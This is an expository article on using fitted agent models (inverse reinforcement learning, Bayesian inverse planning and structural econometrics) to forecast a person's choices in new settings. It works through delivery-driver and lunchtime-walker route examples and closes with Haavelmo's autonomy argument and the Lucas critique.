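# Predicting what a planning agent will do in settings its data do not cover

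## What does it mean to run a fitted agent model in a new setting?

A forecaster can use a model of an agent's goals to predict its behaviour in settings where nobody has yet observed it. The forecaster first fits the model to choices the agent made in one environment, then specifies a different environment and works out what an agent with those goals would do there. Economists use this method to predict responses to taxes that no government has yet tried, engineers use it to predict the movements of drivers and pedestrians, and psychologists use it to explain how people infer one another's intentions.

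A driver delivers parcels in the northern district of a city, and a tracker in her van has recorded several months of trips. Her employer plans to move her to the southern district, where she has never worked, and wants to know which roads she will take. The recordings include no southern roads, so a forecaster can't count how often she uses each one. But they include many choices between a quick road and one with fewer turns across traffic, or between a toll bridge and a detour. The forecaster can use these choices to estimate how many extra minutes she will accept to avoid a toll or a turn across traffic. With those estimates, a street map of the southern district and a list of delivery addresses, the forecaster can compute a probability for every route she might take.

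### The parts of an agent model

Most of this work uses the notation of the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the common framework of the economic and machine-learning literature. The part that describes the world is the *setting*, or environment. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it in each state, and a *transition rule* p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the driver, a state is a junction, an action is a choice of road out of it, and the transition rule is the street map. The result of the driver's action is close to certain, but when a golfer picks a club and a type of shot, the ball may land in any of several places (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009, *Action understanding as inverse planning*). "Markov" means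 that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the description of the state has to include anything in the past that still matters.

The rest of the notation describes the agent. A *reward* r(s, a) is a number that the model attaches to a state or an action to represent what the agent wants; economists call it utility or payoff. Forecasters often write it as a weighted sum of features, a form that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out as

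r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

Each φ is a measurable property of the action, such as minutes of driving, tolls paid or turns across traffic, and each w is the weight the agent puts on that property. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer with enough data could estimate it directly. (Economists use "policy" for taxes and regulations, and call π a decision rule or a conditional choice probability.) The *planner* is the assumed procedure that turns a reward, a set of beliefs and a setting into a policy. *Optimality* is one such procedure, in which the agent always takes the best action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists it among the three most common, with Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy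 maximisation. Under both of these, the agent probably chooses well but occasionally chooses badly.

How an agent plans affects its behaviour as much as its reward does. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes two people with similar tastes who both set out for a vegetarian café and both find a doughnut hard to resist once it is close. One plans as if her later self will stick to the plan, so she takes the shortest road, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. The other foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Their rewards and map are alike, so the difference in their paths comes from how they plan.

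The usual planner in the field is *softmax choice*, by which an agent picks better actions more often, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

In the upper line, the sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Q therefore counts both an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows. In the lower line, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ measures noise. Suppose the driver's weights give the toll bridge a Q of −20 and the ring road a Q of −22, in units equivalent to minutes. She takes the bridge about 88 per cent of the time if σ = 1 and about 62 per cent if σ = 4. Her probability of taking the bridge approaches 100 per cent as σ approaches zero, and 50 per cent as σ grows.

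An *agent model* consists of a reward, a planner and beliefs, fitted together to observed choices. Evans and his co-authors specify theirs by the agent's starting beliefs, its utilities, the type of planner, the strength of its bias towards the present and its noise. None of these describes the layout of streets or shops, so a forecaster can use the model in a new setting.

### What carries over and what changes

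To apply the model to the southern district, the forecaster keeps the reward weights, the planner, its noise and its discount factor, but replaces the map, the roads available at each junction and the starting point. The forecaster then computes a new policy from these inputs. This assumes that the driver's preferences stay the same when the streets change, which needs its own defence.

Beliefs need more care. The driver knows the northern district well but barely knows the southern one. Her current beliefs about roads are of little use there, but the way she forms beliefs can carry over. In Baker and his co-authors' general scheme of action, an agent's general preferences and general knowledge of the world apply across situations, while it forms particular goals and beliefs anew in each. Evans and colleagues give a formula for how beliefs form. Their agent starts with a probability for each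 way the world might be and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation, so someone who believes a noodle shop is open will walk there and change plans on finding it shut. Many models simplify this by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the facts, which economists call rational expectations. This amounts to assuming that the driver has a good satellite navigator from her first morning in the southern district.

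*Behavioural cloning* uses neither a reward nor a planner. It learns the policy by treating each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example, without assuming that the actions served any purpose. For the driver, the simplest clone is a table of how often she takes each turn at each junction, such as left nine times in ten. It has no rows for southern junctions. A clone that uses features instead of junction names can make predictions in the south. If the driver usually left northern junctions by the wider road, it will predict the wider road again. But a plain clone of this sort does not work backwards from the destination over the new streets. An agent model does this for each map, so a closed road two kilometres ahead changes the probability of a left turn now.

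Economists make the same distinction between a structural model, whose parameters describe preferences and constraints, and a reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that a reduced-form model can also forecast the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough for the model to include policy as an input. Structural models are meant for changes that have no close precedent.

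### Four kinds of novelty

A setting can be new in several ways, some of which make forecasting harder than others. These ways are ordered below so that each removes something the forecaster could rely on in the one before.

The mildest case is *a new start or destination on a known map*. The driver stays in the north, but a customer opens a warehouse on a street where she has never delivered. Every road is familiar, and the recordings may show her at most of the junctions she will pass. Her policy still changes, because the value of a turn depends on where it leads. In the mazes that Baker and his co-authors use, each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal. A new destination changes where the penalties stop, so the forecaster must recompute every Q on the map. The forecaster must also know the destination or put probabilities on the candidates, since it can't be inferred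 from the weights on tolls and minutes.

The next case is *a new map with familiar features*, as in the move to the south. Whether the model can make predictions there depends on the form of its reward. A model that stored weights on minutes, tolls and turns can score any road for which someone has measured those three things, whereas a model that stored one number for each northern street has no values for southern streets. The forecaster no longer has any observations of the driver at the relevant junctions and relies entirely on the features to link the two districts.

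*Options or features never seen* break that link. Suppose the southern district lies across a river and has a car ferry. No northern trip involved a boat, so the recordings don't show how the driver feels about waiting for one, and the fitted reward has no weight for it. Arora and Doshi observe that a learned reward may simply need extending to new states, but the extension requires another source, such as a survey, the habits of other drivers, or an assumption that an hour on a ferry is as tiresome as an hour in traffic. A motorway that opens next year is also a new option, but if minutes and tolls describe it fully, the old weights cover it, and predicting whether the driver will take it is no harder than predicting routes on a new map.

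The hardest case is a setting that changes because other agents respond. If the firm moves one van south, traffic there barely changes, but if it moves three hundred, their routes and the congestion determine each other. The forecaster then cannot look up the transition rule beforehand and has to find an equilibrium. This is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is the one the planner would choose under the conditions that all the policies together produce.

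Denmark's car taxes are an example from economics. The country has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has changed little, so there is little data on the effect of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, using a model where people own cars and trade them with one another, and then computed new equilibria under other tax rates. Holding used-car prices at their old level would have missed part of the effect of a new tax rate, because those prices depend on what everyone else buys and sells.

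When there are too many agents to model individually, modellers use mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) fits a reward in such a game while holding the population at its observed distribution. This is reasonable for explaining recorded behaviour, but in a changed setting the population would settle into a different distribution, which the forecast has to include.

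### Where the method comes from

Three groups of researchers arrived at this method with different purposes. Economists came first, and their aim throughout was to predict the effects of changes in economic policy. Their approach, structural econometrics, goes back to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, a research institute for economics. It took its present form after the 1950s, when Richard Bellman's dynamic programming gave economists a way to compute the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty. In 1973 Daniel McFadden derived choice probabilities for single decisions from a model of utility, and in 1987 John Rust extended this work to decisions that unfold over time.

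In machine learning, the idea appeared in a short paper by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy from a given reward. Ng and Russell intended IRL for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for building artificial agents that could learn a task from a demonstration when nobody could write down its reward.

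The psychologists wanted to explain an everyday skill. Earlier experiments had suggested that infants in their first year expect an actor to go on taking the most efficient path to the same goal when the surroundings change, which is already a forecast for a new setting. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this into *Bayesian inverse planning*. Their model of planning gives the probability of a sequence of actions for each possible goal and environment. Bayes' rule then turns it round:

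P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

They compared the resulting inferences with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through mazes, so they were trying to predict the viewers' behaviour.

All three traditions model behaviour as planning in a Markov decision process and then invert the model, and all three use softmax choice heavily. Much of this similarity is hard to see because they use different terms.

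| | Structural econometrics | Inverse reinforcement learning | Bayesian inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | utility or payoff | reward | goal, with a cost for each action |
| What an observer sees | conditional choice probability | policy | probability of actions given goal and environment |
| Name of the choice rule | multinomial logit | softmax or Boltzmann policy | softmax |
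| Why choices look random | influences on the agent that the observer cannot see | in maximum-entropy methods, a bonus for varied behaviour | noise in how the agent carries out its plans |

The bottom row shows a difference in interpretation. In the economists' account, the driver always takes the road that is best for her that day, and looks erratic only to someone who does not know about her headache or the parcel she forgot. But Rawat and Rust show that the economic model and maximum-entropy IRL give the same choice probabilities and the same equation for V when these hidden influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about fitting, showing that one leading IRL method and three estimation methods from economics solve optimisation problems of the same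 class.

The remaining difference between the fields is mostly in what they do with the fitted model. In much of IRL, researchers use the reward to train a machine, such as a helicopter that learns its manoeuvres from an expert pilot. Arora and Doshi list predicting another agent's behaviour as a separate use, and name predicting taxi drivers' routes among its first applications.

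## How is such a forecast computed?

A forecaster has recorded choices from one setting and wants probabilities for choices in another. They first write the assumed planner as a program, use it to compute how probable the recorded choices would be under each candidate reward, and from this work out how credible each candidate is. They then run the planner in the new setting for every candidate and average the resulting choice probabilities, weighting each candidate by its credibility.

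### The planner as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a programming language with built-in tools for probabilistic inference. Their simplest agent knows its surroundings and values later rewards as much as immediate ones. In state s it picks action a with probability

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α EUₛ[a])

EUₛ[a] = U(s, a) + E[EUₛ′[a′]], where s′ ~ T(s, a) and a′ ~ C(s′).

U is the utility, or reward, and T is the transition rule. The number α sets the strength of the softmax and is the inverse of the noise σ used earlier. EU corresponds to the earlier Q. It averages the utility that follows an action over the agent's own later choices, so it includes the effects of mistakes the agent will probably make.

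In the code, two short functions call each other. The first takes a state and returns the probability of each action, using the second to score the actions. The second adds an action's immediate utility to the score of what follows, which it finds by calling the first function at the next state. The calls stop when the agent reaches a final state, such as a restaurant. The street map affects the computation only through the transition rule and the list of available actions.

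Programs of this kind are easy to alter. A few extra terms make the agent give in to nearby temptations, and Evans's *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* also varies the form of the utility, so that two goods can substitute for each other or be worth more together. The forecaster's reasoning is a second program that contains the first. WebPPL allows one inference to contain another, as *Social cognition* explains in the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*. In the inner inference, the agent works out what to do, and in the outer one, the forecaster works out what the agent wants.

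Some planners are easy to run but give no usable formula for the probability of a particular path. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2017) models agents with randomised path-planning algorithms of this kind. It proposes Monte Carlo methods, which use estimates from random simulation in place of the formula.

### From recorded choices to a forecast

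Let θ stand for everything the forecaster does not know about the agent, such as its reward weights, its noise and its beliefs. If the planner is right, the probability of the recorded choices D is the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

P(D | θ) = C(a₁; s₁, θ) × C(a₂; s₂, θ) × … × C(aₙ; sₙ, θ).

This is the likelihood. The posterior P(θ | D) is the likelihood times a prior P(θ), rescaled so that the total is 1. The prior expresses how plausible each θ was before any data came in. Evans and colleagues gave every parameter a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the ranges into a grid, and computed the posterior at each grid point. This method is exact apart from the spacing of the grid, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million agents, and the program has to solve the planning problem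 for every one. With more parameters, researchers draw random samples from the posterior or keep only the θ that fits best.

The forecast for a new setting w′ averages over whatever uncertainty remains. For a path τ′ through that setting,

P(τ′ | D, w′) = ∫ P(τ′ | θ, w′) P(θ | D) dθ.

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. In practice, the forecaster draws a θ from the posterior, solves the planning problem in w′, simulates a path, and repeats this many times. The share of simulated paths that include a given road is the forecast for that road.

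When only the goal is unknown, the integral becomes a sum over goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe give this form in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. In one of their examples, a mouse runs through a simple maze to a piece of cheese from several starting places. It may want only the cheese, or it may want to pass through a particular spot on the way. The first goal is simpler, so it has the higher prior probability. A first run that crosses the middle of the maze fits both goals. If later runs also bend through the same spot, the posterior probability of the second goal rises, and the forecast for a new starting place moves from the direct path towards the bent one.

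A forecaster can easily replace the setting only if they have kept it separate from the agent. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a strong dislike and that satellite tracker error is not random behaviour. Either confusion would make a forecast for the delivery driver's new district less accurate. If the model records the one-way streets in the north as roads she strongly dislikes, it won't apply the restrictions on one-way streets in the south. If it attributes the tracker's errors to her, it makes her look more erratic than she is, and the forecast for the south will include that noise even if her new van has a better tracker.

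Someone must also describe the new setting in a form the planner can use. For roads, a digital map already provides most of that description. For less orderly scenes, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) uses neural networks to turn pictures and text into a small symbolic environment, then runs Bayesian inverse planning on it.

### A walker chooses between a café and a doughnut shop

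A small example shows the whole calculation. A walker goes out for lunch and chooses between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. In layout A the café is two blocks away and the shop one, and she picks the café on 73 per cent of trips. In layout B both are one block away, and she picks the café on 77 per cent. Suppose the records cover many thousands of trips, so that these percentages are close to exact. (After a few dozen trips, many other explanations would fit about as well.)

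Let g be the amount by which she prefers the café's food, c the cost to her of walking one block, and α = 1. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the café equals the difference in utility between the two places. This gives one equation for each layout:

layout B: g = ln(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 1.21

layout A: g − c = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

Subtracting the second from the first gives c ≈ 0.21. Her employer then moves to a district where the café is five blocks away and the shop one. The café is now four blocks further than the shop, so

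g − 4c ≈ 0.35

P(café) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)) ≈ 0.59.

The forecast is that she will choose the café on about 59 per cent of trips. Averaging her past frequencies across the two layouts would instead give about 75 per cent, because that method does not account for the longer walk.

Fixing α at 1 only sets the unit of utility. If α were 2, the fitted g and c would both be half as large, and the forecast would still be 59 per cent. This holds as long as her choices are as noisy in the new district as they were in the data.

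With so much data, the posterior is concentrated almost entirely on one pair of values, and averaging changes nothing. Averaging matters when the posterior is spread out. Suppose g is known to be 1.21, but c is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.41, so the average cost is still 0.21. With the café five blocks away, averaging the two forecasts gives 58 per cent, almost the same as before. With the café fifteen blocks away, plugging in the average cost gives 15 per cent. A walker who hardly minds distance (c = 0.01) would go there 74 per cent of the time, and one who minds it a lot (c = 0.41) only 1 per cent, so the posterior predictive forecast, which is the average of the two, is 38 per cent. The further the new setting is from the old ones, the more the two methods' forecasts can differ.

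### When one choice leads to another

Each of those trips involved a single choice, so a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, would have produced the same 59 per cent if given the extra distance as an input. The planner has an advantage over the regression once a trip involves several choices, because the value of a turn then depends on the roads beyond it.

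In this example, two parallel streets run from west to east. The southern street has junctions A, B and C, and the northern one has D, E and F. Cross streets join A to D, B to E and C to F. The walker has already decided to go to the café at F. She starts at A and walks only east or north. The steep block from B up to E has a cost of 2, and every other block has a cost of 1, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow than 0.21. The softmax strength is again 1.

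*Backward induction* solves such a problem from the destination back to the start. At F there is nothing left to walk, so its value is 0. C and E each have one onward road, to F, and are worth −1. D is one block behind E and is worth −2. At B, going east is worth −2 (−1 for the road and −1 for C), and going north is worth −3 (−2 for the road and −1 for E). Under softmax choice she goes east 73 per cent of the time, so the value of B is the weighted average of −2 and −3, or −2.27. At A, east is therefore worth −3.27 and north −3, and she goes east on 43 per cent of trips.

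Now the council closes the road from B to C. The forecaster deletes that road and repeats the calculation.

| Junction | Value, all roads open | Chance of going east | Value, B–C closed | Chance of going east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (café) | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| E | −1 | 100% | −1 | 100% |
| D | −2 | 100% | −2 | 100% |
| C | −1 | 0% | −1 | 0% |
| B | −2.27 | 73% | −3 | 0% |
| A | −3.12 | 43% | −3.27 | 27% |

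Her chance of going east from A falls from 43 to 27 per cent, although both roads out of A are still open and the same length as before. Her costs and her softmax strength are the same in both calculations. A forecaster who had recorded only how often she turned east at A would still predict 43 per cent.

Real street maps contain loops, so the junctions can't be ordered with each one after all those it depends on. Programs instead sweep over the whole map repeatedly until the values stop changing. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, point out that a shortest path never needs as many roads as there are junctions, which limits the number of sweeps for an agent that never errs. A softmax agent sometimes goes round in circles, so its values settle gradually.

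Sweeping over junctions takes far less computation than listing routes. A district of 20 blocks by 20 has 441 junctions but about 138 billion shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that older models in transport research treated a trip as a choice among whole paths, and that their estimates could be biased because nobody can list every path or observe which ones a traveller considered. The recursive models they describe treat a trip as a series of choices, one road at a time. The forecaster can predict trips between an origin and a destination that never appear together in the data by solving the same problem again with the fitted costs.

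### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known algorithm for fitting costs to routes comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It gives a probability to each whole path:

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Σ exp(−cost(path′)).

The sum runs over all paths from the start to the destination. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the algorithm finds the weights.

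*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. For the same set of trips, a model of that driver should have expected totals equal to these. Many models would meet this requirement, including an implausible one in which the driver avoids interstates on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles until the miles and bridges reach the totals. From all the distributions that match the totals, the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over paths as evenly as the totals allow. The exponential formula above gives this distribution.

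The algorithm computes the formula without listing paths. Its *backward pass* calculates a value Z for each junction, the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from there to the destination. Z is 1 at the destination. At any other junction, Z is the sum of the weights of the roads leaving it, where a road's weight is exp(−cost) times the Z of the junction it leads to. On the small street map with all roads open, Z is 0.185 at B, 0.135 at D and 0.118 at A. The probability of taking a road is its weight divided by the Z of the junction where it starts, so the walker goes east from A with probability 0.368 × 0.185 / 0.118, or 58 per cent.

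The *forward pass* starts from the origin and adds up the weights of all paths to each junction. Combining the two passes gives the expected use of every road. For the steep street from B to E, the forward weight of B is 0.368, exp(−2) is 0.135 and the backward weight of E is 0.368. Their product divided by 0.118 is about 0.16, so the forecast is that she will climb the steep street on about 16 per cent of trips.

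The fitting algorithm compares these expectations with the data. If the walker really used the steep street on only 5 per cent of trips, the model has made it too attractive, and the algorithm raises its cost. With the other costs held fixed, the model's prediction falls to 5 per cent when the cost reaches about 3.25. The full algorithm adjusts the cost weights of all features at once, using the gradient. For each feature, the gradient is the expected total minus the observed total, so a feature that the model predicts too often becomes more costly. When each action has only one possible result, as on a road network, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

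The backward pass gives 58 per cent for the first turn, where the planner of Evans and colleagues gave 43. The costs are the same, so the difference lies in how each planner values a junction with several ways on. Evans and colleagues average over the actions the agent might take. In the maximum-entropy model the value of a junction is the logarithm of Z, which works out as

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

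The log-sum value is always at least as high as the value of the best single option, and it rises when good alternatives are added. At B it is −1.69, compared with −2.27 for the average. After the closure, only one route leads on from B, so the two values are equal, and both planners forecast 27 per cent. Maximum-entropy IRL and the economists' model both use this log-sum rule as their equation for V, and Tran and colleagues also find it in the recursive models of transport research.

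The two planners also treat whole routes differently. The routes A–B–C–F and A–D–E–F both cost 3, and the maximum-entropy model gives each of them 42 per cent. Choosing turn by turn with averaged values gives 32 per cent to the first and 57 per cent to the second, because the routes through B split the probability of the eastward turn. Ziebart and colleagues criticise a close relative of this turn-by-turn rule for the same reason. In their example, three equally good routes receive 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the figures change for the return trip. This uneven split is a fault if people compare whole routes before they set off, but a walker who decides at each corner could well behave this way. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone how a walker chooses.

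According to Tran and colleagues, the path formula requires that every action has a certain outcome, that there is no discounting, that the traveller is sure to reach the destination, and that the sum over paths is finite. The sum can be infinite on any map with loops, even when every road has a positive cost. If the number of possible paths doubles with each extra block, the sum is finite only when a block costs more than ln 2, or about 0.69, so that a path's weight falls by more than half with each block. The lunchtime walker's fitted cost of 0.21 would make the sum infinite on such a map, so a forecaster could not use it directly in this algorithm. When actions have uncertain results, the formula itself needs changing. For that case, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

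### What computation costs on large maps

Fitting usually takes much more computing than forecasting, because the algorithm must solve the planning problem again for each destination every time it adjusts the weights. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes the economists' version of this nested procedure, in which an outer search over weights relies on an inner calculation of V, and calls even the inner calculation "a non-trivial task". Once the weights are fixed, a forecast needs only one solution per destination for each θ drawn from the posterior.

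Ziebart and colleagues worked with a road network around Pittsburgh that had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. To save time, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths between each start and destination, which also kept most loops out of the sum. Such a model cannot represent a driver who takes a route outside that class.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted rewards on a road graph with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded routes. The final run took 1.4 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor working for about seventeen months, even with several measures to reduce computation. The researchers merged each junction that had only one exit into the next junction and split the few with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times as fast in a test region and left accuracy almost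 unchanged. They also started the backward pass from the value of the best path, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. The pass then needed fewer sweeps, which cut training time further without reducing accuracy.

Their main approximation changes the planner so that the model traveller makes softmax choices for the first H steps and then follows the best path. With H = 0 this is an older method that assumes travellers always take the best route, and with no limit on H it is the maximum-entropy model. A horizon of ten steps trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy model and gave the most accurate routes. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all the options nearby and approximate the rest. The gain over the next-best IRL method was only 0.4 per cent for driving, which is weak evidence about how people plan, but it does show that the approximation did not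 reduce accuracy.

A reward also takes far less storage than a policy, because each road segment has one reward value for all destinations, while a policy needs a separate set of turn probabilities for each destination. The Google Maps system can therefore compute all its rewards in advance and run a fast search for the best path when someone asks for directions. That search returns only one route, so a forecaster who wants to know what share of drivers will take each road still needs the backward and forward passes.

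Some choices that suit route recommendation make a reward less useful on unseen roads. To divide the work among machines, the researchers split the world into regions and fitted a separate reward to each, and these rewards performed worse outside their own region. Their most accurate model also includes a separate correction for every existing road segment. One correction made up for an error in the map of Nottingham, which marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed. A newly built road has no such correction, so the model must predict its use only from measured features such as length and speed limit.

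## Why should a model of reasons carry over when a record of actions does not?

The usual reason for expecting a fitted reward to carry over to a new map is that a policy is a joint product of what the agent wants and the setting it acts in. When a council closes a road, as in the walker's street example, it changes the setting and leaves the agent's wishes alone. With *b* for beliefs and *p* for the transition rule,

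old setting: π = planner(r, b, p)

new setting: π′ = planner(r, b′, p′)

A record of actions gives the agent's policy π in the recorded setting, but π alone is not enough to work out π′, the agent's policy in a new setting. Someone who also has the agent's reward function r and its planner can compute π′ for any setting they can describe.

The argument holds only if the recorded choices determine the reward well enough, which they often don't, and if r and the planner stay the same when p changes. Economists have argued about the second condition, invariance, for eighty years.

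### Relations that survive a change

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate the idea. Tests on a flat, dry road will show accurately how the car's top speed relates to the position of the accelerator pedal, and a driver can use this relationship to hold a chosen speed. But the relationship may fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics will still hold, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of changes in the others.

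Haavelmo called this property *autonomy* and treated it as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of the structures that an economy might plausibly have. A relation derived by combining several others depends on all of them, so it is usually less autonomous than its components and never more so.

A policy is a combined relation of this kind. If the delivery driver turns left at some junction nine times in ten, that frequency depends on her dislike of tolls, the price of the toll bridge and the state of the ring road, and a change in any of these can end the pattern. Haavelmo added that mathematics can't show which relations are basic, because anyone can rearrange a set of equations into endless other sets that fit the same observations. The forecaster has to know something about the subject, for instance that councils alter roads more often than drivers' tastes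 change.

Jacob Marschak, an economist of the Cowles group, asked in 1953 when a forecaster can do without a model of an agent's reasons. A monopolist that pays a tax on every unit it sells illustrates his answer. Suppose that at a price of *P* pounds it can sell 100 − 10*P* units a week, that each unit costs £2 to make, and that the tax is *t* pounds. Its most profitable price is 6 + *t*/2 pounds, at which it sells 40 − 5*t* units. If the tax has been £0, £1 and £2 in different years, weekly sales have been 40, 35 and 30 units, and a forecaster can estimate the effect of a £1.50 tax from those figures without a theory of the firm. If the tax has always been £1, sales have been 35 units every week, and a forecaster can't tell from the records what a £3 tax would do. A forecaster who also knows the firm's demand and costs, and knows that it maximises profit, can compute a price of £7.50 and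 sales of 25 units.

That knowledge also lets us use other kinds of variation in place of the missing one. This firm treats a pound of tax the same as a pound of production cost, so its behaviour in years when raw materials became more expensive shows how it would respond to a higher tax. Marschak concluded more generally that many questions about government policy can be answered with only part of the structure, and some with none of it.

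### The Lucas critique

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he criticised the way economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. The models' equations summarised how people had responded to past conditions, such as how much they spent at each level of income. To predict the effect of a new policy, analysts changed the tax or money supply in the model but kept the equations fixed. Lucas objected that the equations came from people's decision rules, which people choose partly according to what they expect. If a government starts to behave differently, people will in time expect different things and adopt different rules, so the equations will change too.

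His simplest example is household spending. In a theory that he took from Milton Friedman and John Muth, a household spends a fixed share *k* of the steady income it expects over the long run, and estimates that income from its present and past earnings. Leaving out random noise, spending *c* in year *t* is

cₜ = k(1 − β)yₜ + kβ(1 − λ)(yₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + λ²yₜ₋₂ + …),

where *y* is income and β is the household's discount factor. The number λ sets how much weight the household gives to earlier years. It depends on how much of the movement in income is lasting and how much is temporary.

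If k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and lasting changes in income have a tenth of the variance of temporary ones, λ is about 0.73, and an extra pound of income raises this year's spending by 28 pence. If the two variances are equal, λ is about 0.38 and the same pound raises spending by 57 pence. An economist who measured 28 pence under the first pattern of income and used it to predict spending under the second would be badly wrong. A tax cut that everyone understood to be permanent would raise spending by 90 pence in the pound. In all three cases k and β are the same, but the household's spending rule, which is its policy, changes with the pattern of its income, which is part of the setting.

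Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting the equations, and by shifting an equation up or down when its recent predictions had all missed in the same direction. This works while conditions drift slowly, because a recent error is then a good guide to the next one. It does not help when a government changes its behaviour in a way not found in the data. Lucas described a statistical model whose parameters wander at random, and pointed out that its short-term errors can be small while the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is infinite. Similarly, a clone that the employer refits every week might predict the driver's next northern trip very well, but this would be no evidence that it could predict trips in the south.

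### Do preferences stay the same?

The critique can also apply to agent models. A driver who pays a toll every day for a year may stop noticing it, so the weight she gives to tolls would depend on where she has worked. Haavelmo had considered a similar case. A shopper may know how much she would buy at each possible price, but after a price changes and she adjusts to it, she may see things differently and form a new plan. Her purchase records would then not reflect any single set of preferences. He suggested adding her previous position to the model as a variable, so that one stable relation might cover all her positions, though he thought that only trying could settle whether such a relation exists. For the driver, the state would have to include the months she has already spent paying tolls.

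Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the empirical record of the structural approach "at best, mixed", because economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. Many economists responded by giving up the approach. The assessment is old, but it is a reminder that a parameter described as a preference may still change from one setting to another.

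An agent whose wishes never change can appear to change them if the fitted reward has the wrong form. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, use an example in which an agent wants to reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way. The discount factor is 0.8 and reaching the goal earns +1. When a certain transition probability is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 for the bad state produces the right behaviour, but when the probability is 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 0.48. Suppose an observer watches the agent in the first setting and fits a penalty of 0.3. That penalty explains everything the agent does in the first setting, but in the second the model wrongly predicts that the agent will accept a lower chance of reaching the goal safely.

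The rule that stays constant in this example is that the agent must not enter the bad state before it reaches the goal. A reward that scores each state separately can imitate this rule about order only for particular probabilities. Xie and colleagues therefore propose learning an ordering of states instead. They give the example of laundry, where people usually fold both sleeves before folding the garment in half, whether it is a T-shirt or a sweater.

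In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter β, and not the expected value of y for a given x. Another contributor could not see the difference, because if y = βx, the right-hand side can only give the expected value of y. The objection is sound for that equation, since a constant β means a constant prediction for each x. But when x leaves out something that differs between settings, β can stay the same while the expected value of y for a given x changes. For example, the lunchtime walker's cost per block may be 0.21 in every district, but how often she picks a café two blocks away still depends on the distance to the doughnut shop.

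Preferences need not be permanent for a model of reasons to carry over. Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe structural invariance as critical for evaluating a programme that nobody has yet introduced, but what must be invariant depends on the change being forecast. The southern forecast requires only that moving the driver south does not change her weights on minutes, tolls and turns. A new contract might change those weights. If she minds a lost minute because her firm pays her by the parcel, she would mind it less under hourly pay, so a forecaster who expects that change should model pay explicitly.

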